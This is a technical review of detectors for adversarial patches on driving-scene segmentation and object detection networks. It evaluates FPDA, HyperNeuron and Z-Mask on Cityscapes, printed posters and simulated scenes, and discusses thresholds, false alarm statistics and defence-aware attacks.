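The selection threshold is based on far more data than the alarm threshold. With a 128×256 map, 1,000 images give 32.8 million values for setting the selection threshold, and about 33,000 of them are above it. Values at neighbouring positions are similar, so they are not independent measurements, but there are still plenty of them. The alarm threshold is based on only one score per image. Setting it at a 1% false alarm rate on 1,000 clean images means relying on the ten highest scores, and the true rate on similar images could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.5% and 1.8%.

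It is also uncertain how well the threshold works on new streets, because all the calibration images came from the networks' training set, where activations may be more regular than in unfamiliar scenes. For the poster, Rossolini and colleagues used the Cityscapes threshold on images from a dashboard action camera in their own car. A carmaker could reduce the mismatch by recalibrating on clean images from its own cameras, taken in darkness and rain as well as in good light.

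### Which layer to read

FPDA reads the first layer where all the network's branches meet, because an attacker could otherwise aim a patch at a branch that FPDA does not cover. In preliminary tests by Rossolini and colleagues, this layer also gave the best detection.

In his thesis, Rossolini lists the layers by their names in the code: layer5 for DDRNet, context path 2 for BiSeNet and conv5-4-k1 for ICNet. He describes them as at or near the last convolutional block, which fits the finding that over-activation increases in deeper layers. But judging by its name, the BiSeNet layer seems to belong to the branch that extracts context. If FPDA reads that branch before it merges with the detail branch, it could miss a patch that acts only through the detail branch.

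The rule about branches can't be used to choose a layer in networks without parallel branches. When Rossolini applied FPDA to two object detectors, he read an early layer in one and a late layer in the other. Co and colleagues also chose HyperNeuron's layer by comparing results. Anyone who applies FPDA to a new network therefore has to search for a suitable layer again, using patched images made for that network.

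### Why small patches are harder to detect

FPDA's score depends heavily on how much of the image a patch covers. In a layer with a 128×256 map, each of the 32,768 positions corresponds to a block of 8×8 pixels in a Cityscapes image. About 33 of these positions exceed the selection threshold on an average clean image. A 300×600 patch covers about 2,800 positions, and a 150×300 patch covers about 700.

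If the positions above the threshold average 5, an average clean image scores about 165. The alarm threshold must be much higher because clean images vary. Suppose a tenth of them contain 90% of the over-activated positions, perhaps because they show unusual buildings or strong reflections. Each of these images then has about 295 such positions and scores about 1,475. To avoid flagging them, the alarm threshold has to be around 1,500.

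A patch must then add about 1,335 to an average scene to set off the alarm. If the positions it over-activates have an average value of 8, it needs about 167 of them. A billboard twice as far away covers a quarter as many positions, so a larger share of them must be over-activated.

| Patch size in pixels | Distance, relative to the first row | Positions covered | Share that must be over-activated |
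|---|---|---|---|
| 300×600 | 1 | 2,813 | 6% |
| 200×400 | 1.5 | 1,250 | 13% |
| 150×300 | 2 | 703 | 24% |
| 75×150 | 4 | 176 | 95% |
| 50×100 | 6 | 78 | Out of reach |

The smallest patch could set off the alarm only if its 78 positions had an average value above 17. Lowering the alarm threshold to 600 would let the patch set off the alarm with 55 positions at a value of 8, but the tenth of clean images that score about 1,475 would also set it off.

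The scores in this example are invented, but the measured scores follow the same order. On BiSeNet, clean images scored closest to zero, and scores rose with the size of the patch. Larger patches also did more damage, so the patches that are hardest to detect tend to be less harmful. But in the poster trial, the alarm went off only in frames taken close to the poster and missed an earlier frame in which several areas were visibly mislabeled.

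Some of this dependence on size comes from adding up the values. If a detector instead averaged the 33 highest values in each image, and every position under the patch had a value of 8, the 150×300 and 300×600 patches would both score 8. FPDA's sum would be four times as high for the larger patch. Averaging the highest values therefore makes small patches easier to detect, but it also makes the detector more sensitive to small harmless objects that cause large activations. Rossolini and colleagues chose their fixed threshold for speed and do not discuss this side effect.

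The map can also be coarser than in the example. Rossolini and colleagues (2023) measured a 32×64 output map at layer5 of DDRNet. On an average clean image, about two of its 2,048 positions exceed the selection threshold. The 300×600 patch covers about 176 positions, the 150×300 patch about 44, and a 50×100 patch only five. The proportions are the same as before, but the score of a distant patch now depends on only a few values.

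The count of covered positions is approximate because each activation in a late layer depends on an area of the image much larger than one block of the grid. A patch can therefore raise activations beyond its own edges, while the surrounding image dilutes its effect near the border. This dilution affects small patches most because nearly all of their area is close to the border.

### Timing

FPDA needs little computation compared with the network. It reads each activation in the layer once to find the maxima, and every later step handles only one value per position. Rossolini and colleagues timed FPDA and HyperNeuron over 8,000 runs and reported the added time as a fraction of the network's running time. They call FPDA's overhead negligible and plot it, but give no figure. HyperNeuron's overhead is 20% to 50%. In the thesis, Rossolini labels the HyperNeuron in the comparison as a GPU version,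 so a slower processor does not explain that overhead.

An overhead of that size can determine whether a detector is usable. A camera that takes 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each frame. If the network takes 25 milliseconds, a detector that adds 20% brings the total to 30 milliseconds, which still fits. A detector that adds 50% brings it to 37.5 milliseconds, so the system has to skip frames or use a smaller network.

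The measurements come from a server with eight NVIDIA A100s, which are powerful data-centre processors. The follow-up work in 2022 and 2023 used the same type of hardware. Rossolini and colleagues did not time FPDA on the kind of embedded computer a car would carry, and no one else appears to have published such timings.

FPDA would probably still take little time there, but its share of the total could change. A segmentation network spends most of its time on arithmetic, while FPDA mostly reads numbers from memory and compares them. On a computer whose memory is slow relative to its arithmetic, FPDA would take up a larger share. The published figures are also averages. A driving system has to meet its deadline on every frame, so a carmaker would need to know the longest delay too.

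## Missed patches and false alarms at different thresholds

FPDA's errors depend on where the defender sets the alarm threshold. For ordinary digital patches the choice is easy, because some thresholds catch every patched image in the tests without flagging a clean one. Choosing a threshold is harder when the attacker knows about the detector or prints the patch as a poster. The false alarm rate of zero in the tests is also weaker evidence than it seems.

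### Ordinary digital patches

Rossolini and colleagues scored Cityscapes validation images with BiSeNet, first clean and then with patches of 150×300, 200×400 and 300×600 pixels. In the gap between the clean and the patched scores lay a band of thresholds that would have made no errors at all. (The paper describes this as introducing no "false negatives", but its explanation makes clear that it means false alarms.)

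In his thesis, Rossolini reports that FPDA perfectly detected patches of all three sizes on ICNet, BiSeNet and DDRNet. HyperNeuron did too, so its extra running time did not improve accuracy against patches that were not designed to evade detection.

Perfect separation means that some threshold catches every patch in these images without a false alarm. Rossolini and colleagues found the band of such thresholds by looking at the validation scores, which is easier than choosing a threshold in advance that falls inside it. If the band is wide, a threshold chosen in advance is likely to work, but only for patches that resemble the ones tested.

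The test also covers many more scenes than patches. Each universal patch appears in every validation image, so hundreds of correct alarms may all come from a single patch. There was one patch per size and network, which makes nine across the three networks. If those nine were a random sample of all the patches an attacker might produce, a detector that caught all of them could still miss up to 28% of the others, at 95% confidence.

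### Patches made to avoid the detector

A defence-aware attack optimises a patch with knowledge of the detector. Rossolini and colleagues made such patches using a weight β that ranges from 0, where the attack optimises only for staying inconspicuous, to 1, where it optimises only for damage. One sentence in the paper, which the thesis repeats, describes β the wrong way round, but the formula beside it and all the results agree with the description here.

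The patches were made at eleven values of β, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and in two sizes, 200×400 and 300×600. The detection test on ICNet compared the scores of 1,000 clean Cityscapes training images with the scores of the same images after adding each patch. Damage was measured separately, as the mIoU on the validation set.

At low β, both FPDA and HyperNeuron detected the patches poorly, but the patches did little more harm than random colours. As β increased, damage and detectability rose together. Rossolini and colleagues conclude that the two are intrinsically linked, as one would expect if a patch needs large activations to cause damage.

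A car has to use the same threshold for every patch it encounters, whereas AUC allows a different threshold for each. Rossolini and colleagues took the best threshold for the 300×600 patch with β = 0.8, whose AUC was 1.0, and applied it to the other ten patches of that size. With this threshold, the detector correctly detected patches with β of 0.8 or more but failed on the weaker ones. They report similar results for BiSeNet and DDRNet.

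The most informative failure is the patch with β = 0.7, which the detector missed only because the threshold was too high. In Rossolini's plot, its ROC curve coincides with the curves for 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, so a lower threshold would have separated its images from the clean ones almost perfectly.

For example, suppose the highest score among clean images is 900, and the lowest among patched images is 2,000 for β = 0.8, 1,200 for β = 0.7 and 600 for β = 0.6.

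| Alarm threshold | Patch with β = 0.8 | Patch with β = 0.7 | Patch with β = 0.6 | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,900 | All caught | Some missed | Some or all missed | No false alarms |
| 1,000 | All caught | All caught | Some missed | No false alarms |
| 550 | All caught | All caught | All caught | Some false alarms |

Thresholds of 1,000 and 1,900 both make no errors on the images used to calibrate with the β = 0.8 patch, so that calibration gives no reason to prefer either. The lower threshold catches more of the patches designed to evade detection, but the higher one is less likely to raise false alarms on clean images that score above any in the calibration set. A defender who expects attackers to know about the detector should choose the lower threshold, provided that the clean calibration images are varied enough to show how high clean images can score.

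How much this matters depends on the damage an undetected patch can do. On ICNet, the most damaging patch that the fixed threshold failed to catch reliably was the one with β = 0.7. The mIoU with that patch is between 0.75, the value for a random patch, and 0.43, the value for an ordinary optimised one. Rossolini and colleagues plot the mIoU but don't state the number or discuss whether that much damage is tolerable.

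They also tested only one way of balancing the two aims, with one optimisation procedure. Another attacker might find a patch that does more harm at the same score. The experiment therefore gives a minimum for what a well-informed attacker can achieve, and the link between damage and detectability has been observed only for these patches.

### Zero false alarms

At the threshold chosen with β = 0.8, Rossolini and colleagues report a false alarm rate of 0.0 for all eleven patches and conclude that clean images are "always classified as safe". But they chose the threshold using the same 1,000 clean images on which they measured that rate. Because the AUC on those images was 1.0, the best cut-off makes no errors on them, so the false alarm rate had to be zero.

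At any given threshold, the eleven ROC curves provide only one measurement of the false alarm rate, because they all use the same 1,000 clean images. These images contain no patch, so their scores don't depend on the β the attacker used.

Even in a fresh test, a detector with a nonzero false-alarm rate could raise no alarms by chance. If a fraction $p$ of clean images set off the alarm, the chance of no alarms in $n$ independent clean images is $(1-p)^n$. The table gives this chance for the two sample sizes in these experiments.

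| True false alarm rate | Chance of no alarm in 500 images | Chance of no alarm in 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 78% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.3% | 22% | 5% |
| 0.6% | 5% | 0.2% |

A detector that flags one clean image in a thousand would raise no false alarms in more than a third of tests on 1,000 clean images. When a test produces no false alarms, the usual 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate is the rate at which the chance of seeing none falls to 5%. This limit is approximately three divided by the number of images, or about 0.3% for 1,000 images and 0.6% for 500, the size of the Cityscapes validation set.

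The 0.3% limit still holds when the defender uses the same clean images to set the threshold, provided the images are independent and resemble those the car will meet. Suppose the defender sets the threshold at the highest of 1,000 clean scores. The false alarm rate on new images can exceed 0.3% only if none of the 1,000 images came from the highest-scoring 0.3% of all clean images, and the chance of that is again 5%. A higher threshold can only reduce false alarms.

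Both conditions are doubtful. The 1,000 images came from ICNet's training set, so their scores may not resemble those from new streets. Rossolini and colleagues also chose the layer partly because it detected patches best in preliminary tests, and the calculation does not account for that choice. Street images are not fully independent, because photographs from one city share buildings, light and a camera. If the 1,000 images carried only as much information as 200 independent ones, the limit would rise to 1.5%.

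The BiSeNet test has the advantage of using validation images that the network had not been trained on, but a weakness is that all 500 come from three German cities.

A larger test for false alarms would take little work, because it requires only footage that contains no patch, not the pixel-by-pixel labels needed to measure segmentation accuracy. To support a claim that the false alarm rate is below one in 10,000, a carmaker would need about 30,000 independent clean images without an alarm. Successive video frames are not independent, so the footage would have to come from many separate places.

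Patch defences are often poorly tested for false alarms. In *False Positives Matter* (2026), Jing, Wang and colleagues criticise defences that locate and remove suspected patches. They show examples in which leading defences also erased faces and shop windows. The usual accuracy scores hardly reflected the loss because the network still found the pedestrians.

Jing and colleagues measure such errors by the share of removed pixels that lay outside any real patch, and by the share of images in which the wrongly removed area is more than a tenth of the correctly removed area. Both measures differ from FPDA's false alarm rate, because a defence can recognise that an image contains a patch and still cover the wrong part of the image. A good set of clean images for FPDA should probably include shop windows, posters and faces, which are common in cities and have already confused other detectors.

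### A printed poster

Rossolini and colleagues ran the test outdoors with a patch printed as a 1-by-2-metre poster. They optimised the patch against ICNet using 1,000 images from an action camera on their car's dashboard, then filmed the poster while driving towards it.

Because printed patches cause weaker activations, they used the lowered threshold, at which 1% of the clean Cityscapes calibration images set off the alarm. The paper shows the results for five frames:

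| Frame | Alarm | Comment by Rossolini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | No | Weaker effect on the segmentation |
| 15 | No | Weaker effect on the segmentation |
| 18 | No | Notable effect, with several areas of the image affected |
| 22 | Yes | – |
| 24 | Yes | – |

They retested the two detected frames with the poster painted over in white, and the scores dropped well below the threshold. This rules out the street itself as the cause of the alarm. It does not show that the adversarial pattern was responsible, because white paint would remove any pattern, adversarial or not. An ordinary colourful advertisement of the same size would have been a better comparison and would also have tested a likely source of false alarms.

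Lowering the threshold further to catch the three undetected frames would also have flagged at least 1% of the 1,000 clean calibration images, because ten of those images exceeded a threshold that all three frames scored below. Patched and clean scores overlapped for the more distant views of the poster, whereas there was a gap between them for the digital patches.

Rossolini and colleagues suggest that missing the early frames could be acceptable, since the poster changed the labels of less than 15% of the pixels outside it. They had no correct labels for these frames, so they counted the pixels whose label differed between the original frame and the whitened one. This count is a reasonable measure of how far the disturbance spreads but a poor one of danger, because a pedestrian 60 pixels wide and 180 tall fills only 0.5% of a Cityscapes image. A patch could erase several such pedestrians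 and stay far below 15%, while a larger disturbance in the sky might not matter.

The poster's small size makes the test hard for the detector. A billboard from the same paper's simulations would fill the same share of the image from almost four times as far away. FPDA might detect a billboard much earlier than the poster, but the billboard would also start to disrupt the segmentation earlier, so the order of detection and disruption could stay the same.

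Five frames from a single approach are too few to estimate a detection rate. The false alarm rate in that city is also unknown, because the paper reports only the 1% from Cityscapes, where the threshold was set to produce that rate. Running FPDA on the 1,000 images used to make the patch would have given a direct estimate, since they came from the researchers' own camera and contained no poster.

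### Detection in ten simulated scenes

Simulation makes it possible to film the same scene with and without a patch. Rossolini did this for the ten scenes he also used for the depth network GLPDepth. The patch was on a roadside billboard in nine scenes and on a truck in the other. The table compares the change in mIoU caused by the patch with FPDA's AUC.

| Scene | DDRNet, change in mIoU | DDRNet, AUC | BiSeNet, change in mIoU | BiSeNet, AUC |
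|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billboard 1 | +0.007 | 1.00 | −0.102 | 0.97 |
| Billboard 2 | −0.017 | 1.00 | −0.043 | 1.00 |
| Billboard 3 | −0.006 | 0.86 | −0.028 | 0.92 |
| Billboard 4 | −0.065 | 0.99 | −0.064 | 1.00 |
| Billboard 5 | −0.010 | 0.99 | −0.051 | 1.00 |
| Billboard 6 | −0.023 | 1.00 | −0.095 | 1.00 |
| Billboard 7 | −0.127 | 1.00 | −0.070 | 1.00 |
| Billboard 8 | −0.030 | 0.87 | −0.029 | 1.00 |
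| Billboard 9 | −0.011 | 0.62 | −0.068 | 1.00 |
| Truck | +0.001 | 0.87 | −0.045 | 0.72 |

FPDA separated the two groups almost perfectly in most scenes, including those with the most damage, but it can also miss harmful patches. The patch on the truck reduced BiSeNet's mIoU by a fifth, from 0.228, and was the hardest for FPDA to detect on that network. On DDRNet, the patch on the first billboard did no measurable harm, yet FPDA detected it perfectly. Damage and over-activation go together on average, but there are large exceptions.

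HyperNeuron, which uses the same layers, performed poorly in much the same cases, with an AUC of 0.61 for the ninth billboard on DDRNet and 0.77 for the truck on BiSeNet. The two detectors summarise activations differently, so the problem probably lies in the activations. Rossolini calls the weak results surprising and says they cast doubt on the reliability of these defences.

A detector with an AUC of 0.87 can catch very few patched images at a usable threshold. Suppose the clean and patched scores follow bell curves of the same width, and the threshold is set for a 1% false alarm rate. The detector would then catch 63% of patched images at an AUC of 0.97, 23% at 0.87 and only 7% at 0.72. FPDA's real scores are unlikely to follow such curves, so its detection rates in these scenes could be higher or lower.

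FPDA's AUCs were above 0.95 on photographs of printed patches, but the clean photographs came from a different collection. The simulated scenes give further reason to doubt those results. Images within each scene differ mainly in the patch, and FPDA's AUC on the same two types of object detector ranged from 0.46 to 0.97 across the ten scenes. Part of the difference may be because the simulated patches barely lowered these detectors' accuracy.

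### New cities, cameras and weather

Each AUC in the simulated scenes describes a single place, but a car has to use the same threshold everywhere. A single threshold can fail even if the AUC is perfect in each place. Suppose clean images score 100 to 200 in one street and patched ones 300 to 400. In another street, with more reflections, clean images score 500 to 600 and patched ones 700 to 800. Each street has an AUC of 1, but a threshold of 250 flags every clean image in the second street, and a threshold of 650 misses every patch in the first. If the two streets contribute equally, the AUC for all the images combined is 0.75.

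FPDA is sensitive to such shifts because it adds up only the most extreme activations. Suppose a layer's maxima have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.7 on clean images. With a selection threshold of 4, an activation counts if it exceeds 1.5 + 4 × 0.7 = 4.3. Suppose also that 33 positions in an average clean image exceed this level, and that the number of positions above a level halves each time the level rises by 0.4. If a new camera with stronger contrast raises all activations by 10%, every position that used to exceed 3.9 now counts. That is about twice as many positions, so the average clean score roughly doubles, from 160 to 320. A simple average of the activations would rise by only 10%.

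A shift in the other direction causes missed patches. Fog reduces contrast, which could weaken the network's response to everything in the scene, including a patch. But fog also makes the scene differ from the clear-weather images used in training, which might itself cause large activations. It is hard to predict which effect would be larger, and no published test appears to have measured FPDA's false alarm rate in fog, rain or darkness. The Cityscapes images used for calibration show daytime streets without heavy rain or snow.

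Object detection provides evidence of the general problem. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) starts from the fact that a camera detector with a fixed confidence threshold misses more objects in bad weather. The project studies whether a separate threshold for each type of weather can recover them, and how many extra false detections this adds. It also notes that average precision, the standard score for object detectors, combines many thresholds and so does not give the error rates at the one in use. Reporting only an AUC for FPDA has the same problem.

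Separate thresholds for different weather could help FPDA too, but each would need its own clean images. Real photographs in bad weather are scarce. Foggy Driving, a collection that *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* describes, has 101 images. If FPDA raised no alarm on any of them, its false alarm rate in fog could still be as high as 2.9%. The car would also have to recognise the weather correctly, because using the fog threshold on a clear day could bring back the errors that separate thresholds were meant to prevent.

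Foggy Cityscapes adds computed fog to clear Cityscapes images. As a first check, a researcher could score the same street with and without fog and see how much the scores of patch-free images change. If they rise, the fixed threshold will cause more false alarms. If they fall, the next step would be to add a patch before computing the fog and see whether the fog also lowers the patch's score below the threshold.

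A new camera is easier to handle, because a carmaker can collect thousands of clean images before selling the car and recalibrate the threshold without labelling them. This corrects the false alarm rate but does not restore the detection rate. If the camera also weakens the patch's activations, as happened with the poster, patched and clean scores may overlap, and recalibration can then reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

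## Locating the patch with several layers or several thresholds

FPDA's score uses one layer and one selection threshold, and it discards the positions of the large activations. Reducing missed patches and false alarms at the same time takes more information. Rossolini and colleagues introduced the detector Z-Mask in a 2023 paper on printed patches at the AI conference AAAI. Z-Mask finds connected regions of large activations, can combine several layers, and covers the suspected patch before the network processes the image again. SpaNN, a detector from 2025, uses a single layer but applies many thresholds to it.

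### From activations to a heatmap

Z-Mask starts by comparing every activation with the clean range of its own channel:

$$z_{c,i,j} = \frac{v_{c,i,j} - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of channel $c$ on 500 clean training images, and the result is called a Z-score. FPDA misses anomalies in channels whose values are usually small, and using Z-scores avoids this.

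A single extreme Z-score is poor evidence of a patch, because reflections and sharp edges can cause one too. A patch raises many neighbouring activations together. Z-Mask therefore resizes each map of Z-scores to 150×300 cells and averages it over windows of decreasing size. If $P_k(z)$ is the map averaged over the $k$-th window, then

$$a_1 = P_1(z), \qquad a_k = P_k(z) \cdot \frac{a_{k-1}}{\max |a_{k-1}|}$$

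The largest window, 64×128 cells, covers about 437×874 pixels of a Cityscapes image and picks out the general area. Each smaller window, down to 8×16 cells (about 55×109 pixels), sharpens the outline within that area. After the last step, Z-Mask averages the absolute values over all channels to get one heatmap for the layer.

The table shows two of these averages applied to one channel, with invented Z-scores. The isolated spike is a single cell, and the patch measures 300×600 pixels.

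| Step | Isolated spike, Z-score 30 | Patch, Z-score 5 throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 64×128 cells | 0.004 | 2.36 |
| Divided by the largest value in the map | 0.002 | 1.00 |
| Average over 32×64 cells | 0.015 | 5.00 |
| Product of the last two rows | 0.00002 | 5.00 |

The spike practically disappears, whereas a method that added up large values would count it as heavily as six cells of the patch.

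Small patches remain difficult. A 50×100 patch with the same Z-scores averages only 0.07 over the large window. A wall that fills the window with Z-scores of 0.2 would get the full weight, while the patch would get only a third of it.

Repeated multiplication also favours the strongest region in the image. If two patches have the same size but one has Z-scores half as large, its heat is a quarter of the other's when two averages are multiplied and a sixteenth when four are. An attacker might exploit this by putting a strong decoy next to a weaker patch, so that Z-Mask covers the decoy and leaves the weaker patch in view. The digital tests of Z-Mask used one patch per image, so they did not include this attack.

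Another possible weakness of the averages is that they use signed Z-scores, so values that alternate between +5 and −5 at neighbouring positions in a channel cancel out. Such a regular pattern may be hard to produce with a poster.

### Combining shallow and deep heatmaps

Rossolini and colleagues observed that early layers locate a patch accurately but also react strongly to harmless objects. Deep layers separate patches from harmless objects much better but blur the position. The large activations that harmless objects cause in early layers mostly do not spread to deeper layers. This fits measurements by Yu and colleagues, who found that the effect of a patch grew from stage to stage in ResNet-50.

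Z-Mask therefore builds a shallow heatmap $H^S$ and a deep heatmap $H^D$. If a heatmap uses several layers, Z-Mask keeps the highest value at each position. It then passes the deep heatmap through a soft threshold, an S-shaped curve that turns low values into almost 0 and high values into almost 1, and multiplies the result by the shallow heatmap. The numbers below are invented.

| Region | Shallow heat | Deep heat | Deep heat after soft threshold | Product |
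|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Shop window | 3.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Road beside the patch | 0.4 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Using both heatmaps removes the shop window, which would have caused a false alarm in the shallow heatmap alone, and the road, which the blurred deep heatmap would have included.

Another soft threshold turns the product into a provisional mask $\tilde{M}$ with values between 0 and 1. The alarm score is the average of $H^S H^D$ over the suspected region:

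$$d = \frac{\sum_p H^S_p\, H^D_p\, \tilde{M}_p}{\sum_p \tilde{M}_p}$$

If $d$ exceeds the alarm threshold, Z-Mask blacks out every pixel where $\tilde{M}$ is above 0.5 and runs the network again. Otherwise it leaves the image unchanged. Because $d$ is an average, it doesn't grow with the area of the patch, unlike FPDA's sum.

The two soft thresholds have eight parameters between them. Rossolini and colleagues fitted these on 500 training images containing patches with known outlines. Some of the patches were optimised to keep activations low, to imitate the weaker signal of printed patches. They set the alarm threshold from the ROC curve on the same clean and patched images.

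According to the settings in Rossolini's thesis, ICNet is the only one of the three segmentation networks on which Z-Mask combines different layers. On DDRNet and BiSeNet, it computes both heatmaps from the same layer that FPDA reads. The two heatmaps then differ only in their averaging, which uses four windows for the shallow heatmap and two for the deep one. Any advantage over FPDA on these networks must therefore come from comparing each channel with its own range and from looking for connected regions, rather than from combining depths. In a test on 100 Cityscapes images with BiSeNet, repeated averages located patches better than a single average of any size tried.

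### Digital and printed patches

The table gives the mIoU outside the patch on the Cityscapes validation images, first without a defence and then with Z-Mask.

| Image | DDRNet | BiSeNet | ICNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.778 → 0.778 | 0.687 → 0.684 | 0.785 → 0.785 |
| Random colours, 300×600 | 0.761 → 0.731 | 0.653 → 0.650 | 0.746 → 0.768 |
| Adversarial patch, 150×300 | 0.702 → 0.741 | 0.475 → 0.663 | 0.625 → 0.748 |
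| Adversarial patch, 200×400 | 0.663 → 0.723 | 0.323 → 0.653 | 0.549 → 0.729 |
| Adversarial patch, 300×600 | 0.532 → 0.691 | 0.220 → 0.621 | 0.430 → 0.747 |

A perfect mask would leave the network about as accurate as it is with a random patch. By that standard, Z-Mask recovered all of the accuracy lost to the largest adversarial patch on ICNet, 93% of it on BiSeNet and 69% on DDRNet.

Two other masking defences did worse with this patch on all three networks. MaskNet, which uses an additional neural network to draw the mask, came close to Z-Mask on DDRNet, with 0.689, but lowered BiSeNet's score on clean images from 0.687 to 0.622. Local gradient smoothing (LGS), which suppresses areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, hardly affected clean images, but BiSeNet scored 0.320 with the largest patch.

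Z-Mask, FPDA and HyperNeuron all detected the adversarial patches in the table perfectly. To find differences between them, Rossolini and colleagues made ten more 300×600 patches for DDRNet, varying how much weight they gave to keeping the activations low. Z-Mask detected these patches better than the other two methods did, including some that did little damage.

On photographs of printed patches, Z-Mask reached an AUC of 0.986 with the object detector Faster R-CNN and 0.987 with RetinaNet, slightly ahead of HyperNeuron and FPDA. These results have the same mismatch between the collections of patched and clean photographs. Rossolini and colleagues had road images with a large adversarial poster for segmentation, but they measured AUCs for printed patches only with the object detectors.

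They also don't give a false alarm rate for clean Cityscapes images at the chosen threshold. The unchanged mIoU on DDRNet and ICNet suggests that Z-Mask rarely covered anything important, but mIoU is an average over classes and can hide a larger loss in one of them. With 19 classes, BiSeNet's loss of 0.003 could mean that the IoU for pedestrians fell by 0.057 and every other class stayed the same.

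### Patches designed to defeat Z-Mask

Every step of Z-Mask up to the provisional mask is differentiable, so an attacker can follow the gradient through the defence as well as the network. Rossolini and colleagues used this to build two attacks:

- The Mask-Attack makes the provisional mask as wrong as possible, either by leaving the patch uncovered or by covering other parts of the scene.
- The Flag-Attack pushes the score $d$ below the alarm threshold, so that Z-Mask never applies the mask.

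Both attacks also try to damage the segmentation, and the weight α on this goal was varied from 0 (only defeat the defence) to 1 (only do damage). Against Z-Mask on DDRNet, neither attack lowered the mIoU more than an ordinary patch did. Where the detection rate fell to zero, the patches did no more harm than random colours. Against MaskNet, some values of α caused larger losses.

This is better evidence than the corresponding test of FPDA, because Rossolini and colleagues attacked the alarm and the mask separately and measured the damage that remained after the defence acted. In an early version of the paper, they called single-layer detectors ineffective against defence-aware attacks, a harsher judgement than in the FPDA paper. But according to the thesis, Z-Mask itself used a single layer of DDRNet, so the result can't be credited to combining layers. Like the FPDA test, it covers only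 the attacks they tried, which did not include a decoy.

### Comparison in simulated driving scenes

In his thesis, Rossolini compared the three detectors in the ten simulated scenes described earlier. The scenes come from CARLA-GeAR, a tool that renders the same views in CARLA with and without an adversarial patch. The table gives his AUCs, averaged over the scenes.

| Network | Task | FPDA | HyperNeuron | Z-Mask |
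|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDRNet | Segmentation | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| BiSeNet | Segmentation | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Faster R-CNN | Object detection | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| RetinaNet | Object detection | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

Rossolini calls Z-Mask the most consistent of the three overall. That is fair for the object detectors but wrong for BiSeNet, where Z-Mask's AUC was only 0.60 at the seventh billboard and 0.65 at the ninth, while FPDA and HyperNeuron both scored 1.00 at those billboards.

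Z-Mask has a large advantage on the two object detectors, where it combines several layers, and little or no advantage on the segmentation networks, where it uses only one. This would be expected if combining layers helps, but the methods also differ in other ways. They use different layers of the object detectors. Rossolini also fitted Z-Mask's parameters on 100 patched images from the nine billboard scenes, while the AUCs of FPDA and HyperNeuron do not depend on having patches in advance. Because this fitting should help Z-Mask, its weak results on BiSeNet are more surprising.

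Rossolini also measured how well masking restored the segmentation. The table shows the change in BiSeNet's mIoU from its value on the same views with no patch and no defence.

| Scene | Patch, no defence | Patch, with Z-Mask | No patch, with Z-Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billboard 1 | −0.102 | −0.053 | −0.002 |
| Billboard 2 | −0.043 | −0.024 | −0.002 |
| Billboard 3 | −0.028 | −0.028 | 0.000 |
| Billboard 4 | −0.064 | −0.030 | 0.000 |
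| Billboard 5 | −0.051 | −0.017 | 0.000 |
| Billboard 6 | −0.095 | −0.059 | 0.000 |
| Billboard 7 | −0.070 | −0.048 | −0.009 |
| Billboard 8 | −0.029 | −0.030 | −0.010 |
| Billboard 9 | −0.068 | −0.059 | −0.048 |
| Truck | −0.045 | −0.002 | +0.005 |

On average, Z-Mask reduced the loss from 0.059 to 0.035, while LGS reduced it only to 0.053. Z-Mask undid a much smaller share of the damage than on Cityscapes, where it undid 93% for the largest patch.

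On DDRNet, most of the patches did little harm, and masking often made things worse. At the sixth billboard, for example, the patch lowered mIoU by 0.023 without a defence and by 0.041 with Z-Mask. The patch at the seventh billboard did by far the most damage, but the thesis gives conflicting results for it. Z-Mask left the mIoU loss of 0.127 unchanged in one comparison and reduced it to 0.036 in another. The unchanged loss would mean that the alarm never went off. This can happen if the threshold is too high, even with Z-Mask's AUC of 1.00 in that scene.

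### How masking changes the cost of a false alarm

When FPDA raises a false alarm, the labels it flags are correct, and the driving system has to decide whether to reject the whole frame. Z-Mask instead hides part of the scene and produces new labels. If it wrongly covers 3% of the image, the rest remains visible, so the error is usually smaller. But the error can also be more dangerous, because a driving system that relies on the new labels has no information about what is under the mask.

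On the ninth billboard's views without a patch, Z-Mask's false masks lowered BiSeNet's mIoU from 0.237 to 0.189, a fifth of its value. This drop was about 70% as large as the one caused by the patch itself. In five of the other scenes, masking did not lower the score on clean images, so an average over all scenes would make the loss look smaller. False masks plausibly cover shop windows and faces, since Jing and colleagues found that other patch-removal methods erased them.

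The black area can also disturb labels outside it. On Cityscapes, blacking out a patch of random colours lowered DDRNet's score from 0.761 to 0.731, although the score excludes the pixels under the patch. Either the mask extended beyond the patch, or the black shape caused more errors in the rest of the image than the random colours did.

Even a mask in the right place does not fit the patch exactly. Rossolini ran Z-Mask on Cityscapes videos with digitally added patches and measured the intersection over union between the mask and the true patch area. For BiSeNet it was 0.66 or 0.75, depending on the patch. At 0.75, a mask that covers the whole patch also covers a surrounding area a third the size of the patch. For a 300×600 patch, that is 60,000 extra pixels, enough to hide five pedestrians who are each 60 pixels wide and 180 tall. A mask that lies entirely inside the patch would leave a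 quarter of it exposed.

The object the patch is attached to also matters. A car usually doesn't need to see a billboard, but masking a patch on a truck hides part of the truck. In the simulated truck scene, masking restored almost all of BiSeNet's average score, but the network could still have missed the truck in some frames.

An attacker could try to design a pattern that makes Z-Mask cover something important. The Mask-Attack partly tests this, because covering harmless areas makes the mask less accurate. The attack did not lower DDRNet's mIoU any further, which suggests that it did not hide large parts of the scene. But a pattern on the back of a vehicle would need to hide only that vehicle, which would hardly change the mIoU.

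A driving system could reduce these risks by treating the covered area as unknown instead of accepting the labels the network assigns to the black pixels. It could then slow down if the unknown area overlaps its path and continue if the area is high on a building. This keeps most of the benefit of masking, because the labels outside that area can still recover.

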